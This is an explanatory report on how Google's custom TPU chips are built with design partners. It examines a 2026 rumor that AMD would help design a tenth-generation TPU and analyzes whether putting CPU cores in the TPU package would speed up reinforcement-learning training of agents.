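# AMD as a custom AI chip designer for Google

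## How a custom AI chip is made and who does which part

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs to train and run artificial intelligence models. Google keeps most of its TPUs in its own data centers and has recently begun selling some to other companies. It owns no chip factory and has never done the whole design alone. For about a decade, it has paid another company, Broadcom, to turn its plans into something a factory can build. According to industry reports from August 2026, summarized by Patrizio (2026) in *Reports*, Google was working on a future TPU with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a newcomer to this business. The size of AMD's job would depend on which part of the work it takes on.

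### What a TPU does

Most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model consists of multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), and a TPU is designed to do that and little else. Google announced the eighth generation in April 2026 as two chips, TPU 8t for training models and TPU 8i for running them. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains that a matrix multiply unit does most of the computation, while a vector unit handles the steps in between, such as rescaling results.

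These units work so fast that ordinary memory would leave them idle much of the time. The chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor in the same package. TPU 8t has 216 gigabytes of HBM and TPU 8i has 288. By Google's bandwidth figures, either chip can read its entire HBM about thirty times a second.

Google links 9,600 TPU 8t chips into one unit, called a "superpod". Data travels between the chips through SerDes (serializer/deserializer) circuits, which combine many parallel signals into one very fast stream and separate them again at the other end. SerDes are among the hardest parts of a chip to get right because they push electrical signals close to the limit of what the wiring can carry. A general-purpose processor called the host CPU prepares data for the TPUs and assigns their work. For the eighth generation, Google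 uses its own Axion processor, which sits outside the TPU package.

### Merchant, semi-custom and custom chips

AMD's Instinct graphics processors (GPUs) are merchant chips, meaning AMD decides what goes into them and sells them to any buyer. AMD has to guess what a broad market will want, and each customer pays for some circuitry it may never use.

A chipmaker creates a semi-custom chip, such as the processor in Sony's PlayStation 5, by adapting its existing designs for one customer. AMD's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, describes these products as customer-specific combinations of the company's CPU, GPU and multimedia technology, and says the customer helps define them.

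A fully custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), starts from the customer's own architecture. SiliconANGLE (2025) classes Google's TPUs as fully custom, in contrast to GPUs, which most of the industry regards as general-purpose. Vendors sell merchant GPUs to many buyers, whereas custom programs, as the investor news site AlphaStreet notes, typically run over several product generations and need close collaboration on everything from architecture to packaging.

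Even a TPU contains ready-made parts from other companies, so "fully custom" is a slight overstatement. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) argue in *TPUv7* that Google is also starting to compete with Nvidia as a merchant vendor by placing TPUs in customers' own facilities. The TPU still counts as custom here because Google's needs shaped the design, whoever uses it.

### From architecture to finished chips

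Three parties do most of the work on a TPU: Google, its design partner, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design.

Google first designs the architecture, which sets how many multiply units the chip has, how much memory it has, and how it connects to its neighbors. Knowing its own AI models helps Google a great deal here. For TPU 8i, its architects removed four units that handled irregular memory lookups in the previous generation and added an engine that combines results from different cores, a step that had slowed text generation. Gupta and Mugazambi report that on-chip delay for such operations fell by a factor of five. At this stage, the partner advises on what it can build within given size and power limits, and TSMC provides the manufacturing process data that set those limits.

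In logic design, engineers write code that specifies what each block of the chip does on every clock cycle. TSMC plays little part in this stage, but it is hard to tell from outside how Google and its partner divide the work. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the graphics chip industry, describes Broadcom as co-developing the core TPU architecture and translating Google's specifications into manufacturable designs. That would mean Google writes the specification and Broadcom works out much of the detail. But AlphaStreet cautions that Broadcom and the cloud companies do not always disclose who does what on a particular chip.

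Designers build much of a chip from IP blocks ("IP" for intellectual property), pieces such as a SerDes, a memory interface or a processor core that their owner has already shown to work in manufactured chips. Google can reuse blocks from earlier TPUs, and the partner supplies the ones Google lacks. Broadcom's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025 describes a platform for custom chips that combines logic, HBM, SerDes, IP cores and processor cores. TSMC and its suppliers provide libraries of basic circuits that suit TSMC's process.

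Physical design turns the code into a physical layout, and it is the core of the partner's job. Software places billions of transistors and routes the wires between them, and engineers then spend months fixing the spots where a signal arrives late or the voltage sags. Google changes its logic where a block won't fit, and TSMC sets the layout rules, such as how close together two wires may run.

Google and its partner verify the design throughout this process, because a bug that reaches silicon can delay the chip by months. Google's engineers simulate the logic to check that it does what the architecture specifies. The partner checks that the layout still matches the logic and meets its timing targets, and uses TSMC's rule files to confirm that the factory can print it.

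The next step is tape-out, when Google signs off on the design and the partner sends the final layout to TSMC. TSMC then makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the circuit. Google and the partner test the first samples. If they find a serious fault, they correct the layout and TSMC has to remake at least some of the masks.

TSMC manufactures the chips. It prints many copies of a die on each silicon wafer, which takes months. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC makes both eighth-generation TPUs on its N3 family of processes. At this stage, Google mainly forecasts how many chips it will want. The partner uses the forecast to order wafers and monitors the yield, the share of dies that work.

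The dies next go into a package with HBM from specialist memory companies. A chip used to be a single die, but many newer designs split the circuitry over several smaller dies, or chiplets, that act together as one chip. This improves yield, because a small die is less likely than a large one to contain a defect, and it lets different teams or companies design the pieces. TPU 8i already has its main compute cores on core dies and the new engine on a separate chiplet die. Dies that work this closely need advanced packaging, which places them side by side on a layer of very fine wiring or stacks them directly on top of one another. Google specifies how much memory and power the package must handle. According to Jon Peddie Research, Broadcom oversees the advanced packaging with TSMC.

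The chips are tested before packaging to remove bad dies and again afterward to remove bad assemblies. The partner is responsible for this testing but can outsource it. Broadcom uses outside companies for a large majority of its assembly and test work, including TSMC and the packaging specialists Amkor and Advanced Semiconductor Engineering. Google then tries the chips in real servers with its own software.

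The last step is volume supply, which involves no design work. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom rather than from TSMC, and pays Broadcom a margin on them, according to Patel and colleagues. This arrangement will probably continue, since a Broadcom filing that Converge Digest summarized commits the company to both developing and supplying custom TPUs for Google's future systems.

### Why Google hires a partner at all

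Google has its own chip architects and the money to hire the rest of the staff, so it could in principle do the work itself and deal directly with TSMC. One contributor to the industry forum SemiWiki says that IP is a big reason companies use design partners, and that Google worked with Avago (which later bought Broadcom and took its name) because Avago had the best SerDes. In another SemiWiki discussion, a participant doubts that Google could do the job better in-house than Broadcom, given Broadcom's experience. These are forum opinions, but they are consistent with Broadcom's description of its role in custom chips in its annual report.

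Another reason for Google to use Broadcom is that a physical design team is very busy in the run-up to tape-out and much less busy after it. Broadcom can move those engineers to another customer's chip, whereas Google would have to find enough chips of its own to occupy them. Broadcom can also spread the cost of developing a fast SerDes over many products, because it sells network switches and other connectivity chips, while Google would be paying to develop one mostly for TPUs.

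The customer pays the partner's margin and becomes somewhat dependent on the partner. AlphaStreet notes that switching costs rise once a customer has deployed a platform at scale, and the first SemiWiki contributor thinks only a big price difference would make a customer change partners, because trust matters so much. Google has reduced its dependence on Broadcom. Tom's Hardware reports that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek joined Broadcom as a design partner for the eighth generation, ending the exclusive role Broadcom had held since 2015.

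### Why volume makes a one-off design worthwhile

Designing a custom chip costs roughly the same whether the customer orders a thousand or a million. The maker of a merchant chip recovers its design cost from many buyers, while a custom chip's one customer has to bear it all, either directly or through the chip's price. A custom design therefore makes sense only if that customer orders enough chips.

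Suppose designing a chip costs $500 million, and each finished chip costs its owner $5,000 less than a merchant chip that does the same work. Both figures are illustrative and do not describe any actual TPU.

| | 50,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Design cost (illustrative) | $500 million | $500 million |
| Design cost per chip | $10,000 | $500 |
| Total saving on the chips, at $5,000 each (illustrative) | $250 million | $5 billion |
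| Result after design cost | loss of $250 million | gain of $4.5 billion |

The break-even point is the design cost divided by the saving per chip, here 100,000 chips. Below that the customer should buy merchant chips.

A million chips is a realistic number for Google. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has alone committed to up to one million TPUs, according to The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia*. Patel and colleagues put the first 400,000 at about $10 billion in finished racks, or about $25,000 per chip including its share of the rack. A design cost of $500 per chip is about 2% of that price, and a design cost of $10,000 would be 40%.

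Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, cost Google about 44% less per chip to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, with roughly 10% lower peak performance. They attributed the saving largely to Nvidia's margin, which is higher than Broadcom's already large one and applies to the whole system. This is an outside estimate, and the gap depends on Nvidia's prices.

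The volume also has to come quickly, because each new generation has its own design cost. Google added to that cost when it split the eighth generation into two chips, TPU 8t and TPU 8i. To the extent that they need separate designs, each has to sell enough units to cover its own design cost.

### Four roles a partner can have

A company that "works on" a TPU could be doing any of four quite different jobs.

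- Licensing IP blocks. The partner hands over the design of, say, a processor core, and Google or another partner builds it into the chip. The licensor makes nothing and ships nothing.
- Supplying a chiplet. The partner designs a complete die and has it made, and the die goes into the package next to Google's own. The partner answers for that die and for its connection to the others, but not for the whole chip.
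- Providing physical design and packaging. The partner turns Google's logic into a layout and designs the package as a paid service. Google then buys the wafers and runs the supply chain itself, or has someone else do it.
- Delivering the finished chip. The partner takes on everything after the specification and sells Google packaged, tested parts. A former Broadcom customer on SemiWiki describes this arrangement: Broadcom did all the design, dealt with packaging and testing, and shipped packaged chips.

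One company can hold several of these roles. Broadcom's work on the TPU includes providing its own SerDes, doing the physical design and delivering the chips. Revenue varies greatly by role, because a licensor collects a fee while the supplier of finished chips books the full price of every unit.

### AMD

AMD designs chips and has other companies make them. TSMC produces the wafers for its current main processors, and contractors in the Asia-Pacific region, including two joint ventures with China's Tongfu Microelectronics, package and test them. AMD therefore already manages most of the stages above, but mainly for products it defines itself and sells to many buyers. Its revenue reached $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (TechSpot, *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth*, 2026). The data center business, which consists mostly of EPYC server CPUs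 and Instinct GPUs, brought in $8.5 billion, or 64% of the total (Kovar, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, 2026). AMD reports semi-custom chips together with graphics cards in its gaming line, which brought in $773 million, down 40% from a year earlier (凤凰网科技, *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%*, 2026). Semi-custom work therefore accounted for at most about 6% of AMD's sales that quarter.

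## What the August 2026 reports said and what has been confirmed

The claim that AMD is working on a TPU rests on one four-sentence paragraph in a note that SemiAnalysis wrote for paying clients. SemiAnalysis is the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' estimates of TPU costs. By mid-August 2026, a user who goes by Sean had quoted the paragraph on X, and technology news sites took it from his post.

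### How one paragraph became many reports

Tom's Hardware published *Google reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU* on August 16, crediting the story to SemiAnalysis "via Sean" and quoting the paragraph. On August 18, Patrizio linked to that article, Sean's post, and a Seeking Alpha item about how an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush reacted to the rumor. He attributed the claim to "a number of industry reports", which sounds as if several newsrooms had reached the same conclusion.

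Later coverage has the same origin. *传闻谷歌找上 AMD，扩展 TPU v10 合作对象* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, presents the story as a market rumor in a leaked SemiAnalysis report. tbreak, a Gulf technology site, relied on Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *Marvell, AMD Reportedly Shake Up Google TPU Race* covers the rumor alongside Marvell's chip agreement with Google from the same week. It cites Reuters for the Marvell agreement and Tom's Hardware for AMD, so Reuters probably had no AMD story of its own at that point.

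These reports therefore count as one piece of evidence. A second would have to come from someone with independent knowledge of the project, such as an engineer at either company or a supplier that had received orders for it.

Reports also stated the claim more firmly as it spread. SemiAnalysis wrote that "market chatter suggests" a collaboration. Tom's Hardware said in its opening sentence that Google was teaming up with AMD, though it attributed this to the note. Patrizio wrote that the two companies were exploring a hybrid accelerator. By August 18, Zhitong Finance's *Rumor has it that Google (GOOGL.US) will join hands with AMD (AMD.US)* (2026) reported that SemiAnalysis believed Google would have AMD design the tenth-generation TPU and would draw on AMD's experience in CPUs, packaging and networking. The quoted paragraph doesn't mention networking. That idea may have come from Tom's Hardware,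 which had included interconnects in its own list of things Google might want from AMD.

IT之家 made a smaller error. SemiAnalysis had singled out AMD's strength in SoIC, a TSMC method of stacking dies vertically, but IT之家 wrote "SoC", the abbreviation for system on a chip.

SemiAnalysis has a good record on TPUs. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) write in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that the firm was the first to reveal that Google was selling TPUs outright as well as renting them through its cloud. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) add in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since become TPU customers. This is the firm's own account, but it's a reason to take its TPU rumors more seriously than most. But SemiAnalysis presented the TPU sales as its own finding and the AMD project only as chatter, which suggests that it was much less sure about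 AMD.

### What SemiAnalysis wrote and what the press added

Only the first of the four sentences contains the claim that Google is working with AMD on "a TPU project in the v10 generation". Google's name is in square brackets there in the published quotation, so someone replaced the original word, probably a stock ticker. The last sentence includes Google's name without brackets, which leaves little doubt that Google is the customer.

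The phrase "a TPU project" is narrower than most of the headlines. The tenth generation will probably be a family of chips, like the eighth, and Ibarra and colleagues mention "various v9 / v10" chips among those that SemiAnalysis's paid model covers. AMD could be working on one of the tenth-generation chips, or only part of one, while Broadcom or MediaTek handles the rest.

SemiAnalysis adds that this would be AMD's "first real involvement" in a custom AI chip, even though AMD has a custom silicon team. It suggests that Google might be interested in AMD's intellectual property, especially in advanced packaging and SoIC. It says AMD's CPU designs "could also be a draw" because Google and its customers want TPUs with CPU cores in the same package for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did.

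SemiAnalysis says that AMD is rumored to be working on a v10 project and, separately, that Google wants TPUs with CPU cores in the package. It does not say that AMD's project is such a TPU. The press made that connection. Tom's Hardware did so cautiously, writing in its headline that the chip "could integrate" CPU cores, while tbreak wrote that the project "centres on a hybrid design".

Linking AMD to a hybrid TPU v10 is a reasonable guess, since AMD is best known for CPUs. But most of the coverage missed Mujtaba's *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”*, which had reported by June 2026 that MediaTek was building a ninth-generation TPU with a CPU die in the package. If that's right, Google does want hybrid TPUs, but it doesn't need AMD to get one. A hybrid v10 would also not be the new kind of TPU that Tom's Hardware thought the AMD project might point to.

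Tom's Hardware also thought AMD was unlikely to implement the standard v10 chips for training and inference. It reasoned that Google has developed nine generations of TPUs with Broadcom and hardly needs AMD for a conventional one, so Google must want something that only a CPU maker can provide. tbreak attributed this judgment to SemiAnalysis, but in the Tom's Hardware article it is the journalist's own, and the quoted paragraph contains nothing like it.

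The paragraph's argument for ruling AMD out of the standard chips is weak. Google already had Broadcom when it brought in MediaTek, which according to Mujtaba developed the eighth-generation inference chip. That chip was a conventional TPU. Price or the wish for a second supplier can be reason enough to hire another partner, and either could apply to AMD.

### Which job AMD could have

The table compares each statement in the coverage with the four roles a design partner can have.

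| Statement | Made by | License IP blocks | Supply a chiplet | Physical design and packaging | Deliver the finished chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD is working on a v10 TPU project | SemiAnalysis, as market chatter | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| AMD's packaging skill is a reason | SemiAnalysis | poor fit | good fit | good fit | good fit |
| AMD's CPU designs could be a reason | SemiAnalysis | good fit | good fit | poor fit | possible |
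| The project is a hybrid chip | Tom's Hardware, tbreak, Patrizio | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| AMD is unlikely to implement the standard v10 chips | Tom's Hardware | possible | possible | only for a special version | only for a special version |

Packaging is poorly suited to licensing because the skill lies mostly in doing the work. TSMC owns the SoIC process, and AMD has experience designing products around it. Google couldn't get much of that experience by licensing a processor core. Conversely, AMD's CPU designs would be an odd reason to hire it for layout work alone.

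The chiplet role easily fits both of SemiAnalysis's reasons if the chiplet is a CPU die that AMD helps join to Google's own dies. Delivering a complete hybrid chip would also use both skills, but would be a much larger job for a company that has never made a custom AI accelerator. The chiplet is therefore the better guess, but only if SemiAnalysis guessed Google's motives correctly.

By "first real involvement", SemiAnalysis evidently meant more than AMD selling EPYC processors as host CPUs for other companies' AI chips, since supplying a standard server processor isn't involvement in designing a custom chip. It is less clear whether the people behind the chatter drew the same distinction, because someone speaking loosely might describe supplying host CPUs as working on a TPU project.

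### Wedbush's comment and AMD's share price

Wedbush analyst Matt Bryson treated the story as a rumor and offered no information of his own about the project. According to Zhitong Finance, he wrote that if Google chose AMD over Broadcom, Marvell or Intel, it would be a trend worth watching. Zhitong Finance summarized Wedbush as expecting drastic changes in the semiconductor industry if the story is true, which goes further than Bryson's quoted words.

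His condition also goes further than SemiAnalysis's claim. Choosing AMD "rather than" Broadcom implies that AMD would take over the main partner's job. If AMD only licensed a CPU core or supplied a chiplet, Google would still need Broadcom or another company to do the physical design and deliver the chips.

Bryson thought the rumor was informative even if nothing came of it, because it showed how valuable chip design skills and reusable IP had become. He added that competition is not zero-sum while hardware is scarce. On that view, AMD could win work from Google without taking any from Broadcom, because Google may want more chips than its existing partners can supply.

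AMD's shares were down more than 3% and Google's nearly 1% in premarket trading on Tuesday, August 18, Zhitong Finance reported. These figures don't show how investors reacted to the rumor, because the Tom's Hardware article had appeared on Sunday and investors had already had a full day of regular trading to respond.

### What AMD and Google have disclosed

Neither company had commented when tbreak covered the story in mid-August. News coverage through early December 2026 included no confirmation, denial or new detail from AMD, Google or SemiAnalysis. An executive may have addressed the subject at an investor conference or on an Alphabet earnings call without the press connecting it to the rumor.

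AMD had an obvious opportunity to address the reports on November 3, when its chief executive, Lisa Su, presented the third-quarter results. In the abridged Chinese translation of the call in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), she did not mention designing a chip for Google when she reviewed the data center business. She named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as early customers for Helios, AMD's rack of Instinct GPUs. She attributed lower sales of AMD's semi-custom products to the stage of the game console cycle.

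Su discussed other companies' AI chips as a market for AMD's server processors. She called EPYC the preferred host CPU for custom accelerators and cited OpenAI, which chose the fifth-generation EPYC (Turin) for its first custom accelerator platform. Kovar also reports her saying that AMD had won major host CPU (in her words, "head node") deployments with several of the largest model developers.

Her silence about a Google design project is only weak evidence against one. Customers often expect their design partners to keep quiet, and a chip years from production would not affect the sales forecasts investors had come to hear. Her silence is somewhat stronger evidence against a large signed contract, because AMD would have good reason to tell investors that it had entered Broadcom's market.

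SemiAnalysis has been just as quiet in public. Ibarra and colleagues, writing three weeks after the leak, advertise the firm's v10 estimates without naming a design partner alongside them. But the firm sells such details to clients, so even if it knew more, it would have little reason to publish them for free in a newsletter.

AMD now has a reported link to TPUs, though not the rumored one. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, published on November 15, Google's new TPU 8tx combines the silicon of TPU 8t with AMD's Turin host processors. It is built for confidential computing, which shields a customer's data even while the machine processes it. TechRadar thinks Google passed over Axion, its usual host CPU for this generation, because Google's audited software for confidential computing runs only on x86, the instruction set that AMD's and Intel's processors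 use.

For TPU 8tx, AMD supplies a merchant chip that sits outside the TPU package, which doesn't fit any of the four partner roles. The product does show that Google will put an AMD processor next to a TPU when it has a specific reason to. The August rumor may have been a garbled account of AMD and Google's work on 8tx. The main point against this is that the rumor specified the v10 generation, which is unlikely to be an accidental reference to an eighth-generation product.

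### When a tenth-generation TPU might appear

Google has given no date for the tenth generation, and SemiAnalysis's paragraph doesn't include one. The best available guide is how often Google has announced new TPUs. It announced the sixth generation, Trillium, in May 2024, the seventh, Ironwood, in April 2025, and the eighth in April 2026 (Bajarin, 2026, *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck*). If Google keeps to one generation a year, it will announce the ninth in spring 2027 and the tenth in spring 2028.

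Customers would have to wait longer. Ironwood was on sale by November 2025, about seven months after its announcement, and a similar gap would put the first v10 chips on sale in late 2028. A version with AMD's involvement could come later still, perhaps in 2029. Chips in the same generation don't all arrive together, as TechRadar's report on TPU 8tx appeared seven months after Google announced TPU 8t, and a partner's first TPU is more likely than most to run late.

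The rumor's timing is plausible on this schedule. To have chips ready in 2028, Google would probably need to send the final layout to TSMC during 2027, and a partner designing a large part of the chip would have to be working on it in 2026. But a project at that stage is easy to change. In August 2026, Google could still have been comparing AMD's proposal with others, and it could have dropped AMD without either company having to disclose it.

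## Why Google might want processor cores inside a TPU package

SemiAnalysis gave reinforcement learning as one technical reason to put CPU cores in a TPU package. AI companies use this kind of trial-and-error training to produce agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and operating software. Training an agent alternates between matrix arithmetic, which suits a TPU, and ordinary programs, which need a CPU. Putting both processors in one package would shorten the time it takes to move data between them, but that only helps if those transfers take up much of the training time.

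### One pass through the loop

Suppose a model is learning to fix software bugs. The training system first starts a sandbox, an isolated environment holding a copy of the faulty code and the tools to run it. The model reads the bug report and writes a command, perhaps to open a file. A CPU runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next command. In the system *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes, this loop continues until the model gives a final answer, reaches its limit on tool calls or text, or hits an error. A program then runs the project's tests and turns the result into a score.

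After many attempts, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It then sends the new weights to the chips that generate attempts, and the cycle repeats. *RollArt* (2025), a paper on training agents across many machines, calls the three stages rollout, reward and training.

| Step | Processor |
|---|---|
| The model writes its next action | TPU |
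| Software reads the action and sends it to the right tool | CPU |
| The tool runs: code, tests, a search or a simulator | usually CPU |
| A program scores the attempt | CPU for tests and fixed rules, TPU if another model is the judge |
| The training software calculates new weights | TPU |
| The new weights go to the chips that generate attempts | TPU and network, with a CPU coordinating |

A simulator can also be an AI model. Gupta and Mugazambi say Google designed the eighth generation partly for "world models" such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generate environments for agents to practice in. Such a simulator runs its heavy computation on the TPU, so training agents with it requires less CPU work.

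The share of time spent on CPU steps varies widely by task. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents on 144 tasks. The model's own work took 40–45% of the total time and tools took 13–24%, while most of the rest was spent starting the sandbox and the agent. Excluding start-up, the tools' share ranged from 0% to 86%. These agents were not being trained, but the rollout stage of training consists of the same work.

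Faster accelerators increase the CPU's share of an agent's running time. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) compared the same agents on two machines. In one workload, the language model took about 88% of the time on the machine with the slower GPU and 77% on the one with the faster GPU, because the tools had not sped up as much. Google would face the same problem with each faster TPU. According to *VenusRL* (2026), an attempt that is waiting for a tool still occupies a slot on the accelerator, which leaves expensive hardware underused.

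### How current TPUs connect to CPUs

The programs that agents use can run on separate machines instead of the host CPUs in Google's TPU servers. *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) recommends cloud machines with Axion processors for running agents. It suggests machines with Intel and AMD processors for a wide range of reinforcement learning work, including calculating rewards.

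Gupta and Mugazambi say that switching to Axion hosts removed a bottleneck in which TPUs had to wait for the host to prepare their data. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google doubled the number of physical CPU hosts in each TPU 8i server. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on Google's talk at a chip design conference, gives the ratio as one Axion for every two TPU 8i chips. That fits with a doubling from the seventh generation, Ironwood, which has a standard configuration of four chips to one host, according to Google's *tpu history report*, an unsigned page on its developer site.

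TechRadar reports that TPU 8t connects to its host through PCIe Gen5 x16, a standard link between a processor and other devices in a server. This link carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, while the chip's HBM delivers 6,528 gigabytes per second, roughly a hundred times as much. Sending everything in the HBM to the host would take more than three seconds.

Google has partly avoided this bottleneck by routing large transfers around the host. Gupta and Mugazambi write that in TPU 8t, TPUDirect RDMA moves data directly between HBM and the network cards, and TPUDirect Storage moves it directly between the TPU and storage. They say TPUDirect Storage effectively doubles the bandwidth for very large transfers. These features weaken the case for moving the CPU into the package, because much of the heaviest traffic no longer has to go through the CPU.

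### What changes when the cores move inside

Putting processor cores inside the package would reduce latency, the delay before data arrives. A small message typically takes around a microsecond to cross a PCIe link and return, while dies in the same package can exchange one in a fraction of that time. Google already saves time within TPU 8i by keeping distances short. According to ServeTheHome, the engine for combining results sits beside the networking circuits at the edge of the chip, so the data doesn't have to travel to a compute die and back or pass through HBM.

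Bandwidth would rise, because a package has room for far more wires between two dies than a circuit board has between two sockets. In Ironwood, the link between the chip's two main dies is six times as fast as a standard link to a neighboring TPU, according to Google's history of the TPU. A CPU die could have a similar connection. But each die has limited edge space for connections, and the HBM and networking circuits also need it.

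The effect on power could go either way. Sending a bit a few millimeters takes less energy than sending it across a board, and Vahdat says Google puts networking on the same chip as computation for this reason. But CPU cores also produce heat, so if they share a package with a TPU that is already near its cooling limit, the matrix units have to reduce their power use by as much as the cores consume.

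Shared memory could remove some copying. With a separate host, software copies data from the host's memory into HBM and copies results back. A CPU in the package could work directly on the data in HBM, as the CPU cores in AMD's MI300A can. This would help most when a program inspects or changes a small part of a large data set that the TPU is using.

HBM is a poor place to run an agent's tools, though, because AI models can already run short of it. *VenusRL* describes how, when an attempt pauses for a tool call, other attempts can push its KV cache (the stored results of processing the text so far) out of memory. The accelerator then has to recalculate the cache when the attempt resumes. Putting sandboxes in HBM would make this happen more often. Google could give the CPU cores their own ordinary memory, but data kept there would again need copying.

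### Two cases with a link ten times faster

The illustrative times below assume that the TPU and CPU take turns, and that moving the CPU into the package makes the link between them ten times faster but changes nothing else.

| | Rare exchanges | Frequent exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| TPU work | 800 ms | 2 ms |
| CPU work | 190 ms | 1 ms |
| Time on the link | 10 ms | 1 ms |
| Full cycle | 1,000 ms | 4 ms |
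| Full cycle with the faster link | 991 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Gain in throughput | about 1% | about 29% |
| Gain from a CPU twice as fast instead | about 10% | about 14% |

If the link takes up a fraction *f* of the cycle, making it ten times faster multiplies throughput by 1 / (1 − 0.9*f*). In the first case *f* is 1%, so even a link with no delay could add only about 1% to throughput. In the second case *f* is 25% because, although each exchange takes less time, the processors exchange data 250 times a second rather than once. The benefit depends mainly on how often the processors exchange data and how much work they do in between. When exchanges are rare, Google would gain far more by buying faster CPUs.

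Both gains in the table are also near the upper limit, because the calculation assumes that the TPU sits idle while it waits. In practice, it can work on other attempts. If it always had another attempt ready, a faster link would add nothing to throughput in either case. *VenusRL* shows that this is hard to achieve, because every waiting attempt needs its KV cache and HBM can hold only so many.

Training an agent to use tools looks much more like the first case. *Orchard* (2026), a paper about an open-source system for training agents, reports 0.28 seconds per sandbox command and dozens of commands per attempt. Much of that delay can come from software. *Sandman* (2026), a paper about a sandbox service at Amazon, timed a command that does nothing. The median was 2.0 milliseconds on Amazon's system, 14.3 on one open-source alternative and 203.5 on another. Switching from the slowest of these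 systems to the fastest would save about 200 milliseconds per command, while replacing a PCIe link with one inside the package would save about a microsecond per small message. Commands and their outputs are usually small enough for that second estimate to apply.

One example of the second case is a game simulator that needs a decision from a small model at every step, every few milliseconds. Another is a program that checks each word or fragment of a word before the model writes the next one. CPU cores in the package could also take over from the host the very frequent task of scheduling work for the TPU. If Google does want a hybrid TPU for reinforcement learning, jobs like these are a better reason than the tool calls people usually associate with agents.

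### Whether the cores should come from AMD

If Google needs CPU cores in the package, it could use its own Axion processor instead of AMD's cores. Axion uses cores from the British designer Arm, and Google could put a version of it on a chiplet. Vahdat argues that designing the host and the accelerator together lets Google save energy in ways that are impossible when they are designed independently. Google would lose some of that advantage by using AMD's cores. It could recover part of it by sharing its plans with AMD early enough, but it would still depend on AMD's processor roadmap.

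AMD's cores run x86 software, and agents often practice on existing programs built for x86 machines. But in a June 2026 investor discussion, AMD's head of investor relations, Matt Ramsay, said that while existing code favors x86 in traditional company servers, customers choosing host CPUs mostly want whichever one gets the most out of their expensive accelerators, whether it is x86 or Arm (AMD, 2026). AMD would therefore have to offer Google better cores, since compatibility alone would probably not win it a place in the package.

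Compatibility matters more for the machines that run agents' tools, but those machines can be in another rack. Hu described racks of CPUs that run these tools and sit between traditional servers and GPUs. Several training systems already separate tool execution from the GPUs. *Rufus-Air* spreads tool execution and scoring over a cluster, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a system that keeps sandboxes in a different part of the network from the GPUs. That system also runs each task in its own small virtual machine, because a model in training may write code that damages its surroundings. Running such code on cores with direct access to the TPU's memory would create a security problem that separate racks largely avoid.

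Separate CPUs are also easier to share. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's sandbox system, notes that sandboxes often wait for the model, so an operator can assign the same cores to several of them. This matters for cost. In the production system that *VenusRL* covers, sandboxes accounted for more than 60% of non-GPU spending over three months, even though they used on average only about 8% of a physical machine's memory. Cores inside a TPU package would be harder to share with other jobs, especially ones that needed much memory.

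Putting CPU cores in the package also fixes the ratio of cores to TPUs, and different jobs need different ratios. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) tested ways of dividing a limited number of cores between agent tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require looking things up, one extra core and a limit on simultaneous tool calls cut the delay by a factor of 5.4. Having fewer cores made little difference on a test of function calling. Initial training on text involves no agents, so many of the cores would probably be idle.

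ServeTheHome reports that, at the conference, Google justified separate training and inference chips partly on the grounds that unused silicon takes up area and power. The TPU's users are also becoming more varied. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 customers, from AI labs to retailers. Google could avoid selling idle cores to customers who don't need them by making the hybrid just one member of the tenth generation, alongside ordinary TPUs. But the hybrid would then need enough buyers of its own to pay for its design.

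AMD's forecasts are the main argument on the other side. Hu said servers traditionally had one host CPU for every eight GPUs, but that the number had risen to two and was still increasing. In November 2025, AMD predicted that the server CPU market would reach $60 billion in 2030, and by June 2026 it had raised its forecast to more than $120 billion. AMD has an interest in high forecasts, but Google has also increased the number of hosts relative to TPUs, going from four TPUs per host to two with TPU 8i.

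Most of the growth AMD expects would not require CPU cores in an accelerator's package, however. Hu expects the separate racks for agents to make up more than half of the market. AMD's July announcement, *AAI 2026* (2026), promotes its newest EPYC processors for those racks and as hosts for accelerators. They are ordinary server chips in both roles. The changing ratio is even a reason not to build a hybrid chip, because Google would have to choose the number of cores years before customers used them. With separate hosts, it can change the number when it designs the next server.

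### What TPU 8tx says about AMD's chances

Google chose AMD's processors over its own for TPU 8tx, the confidential-computing system it announced on November 9, 2026. The system also uses TPU 8i's lower-latency network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. According to Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, TPU 8tx also suits small-scale training, and all four eighth-generation systems are "coming soon".

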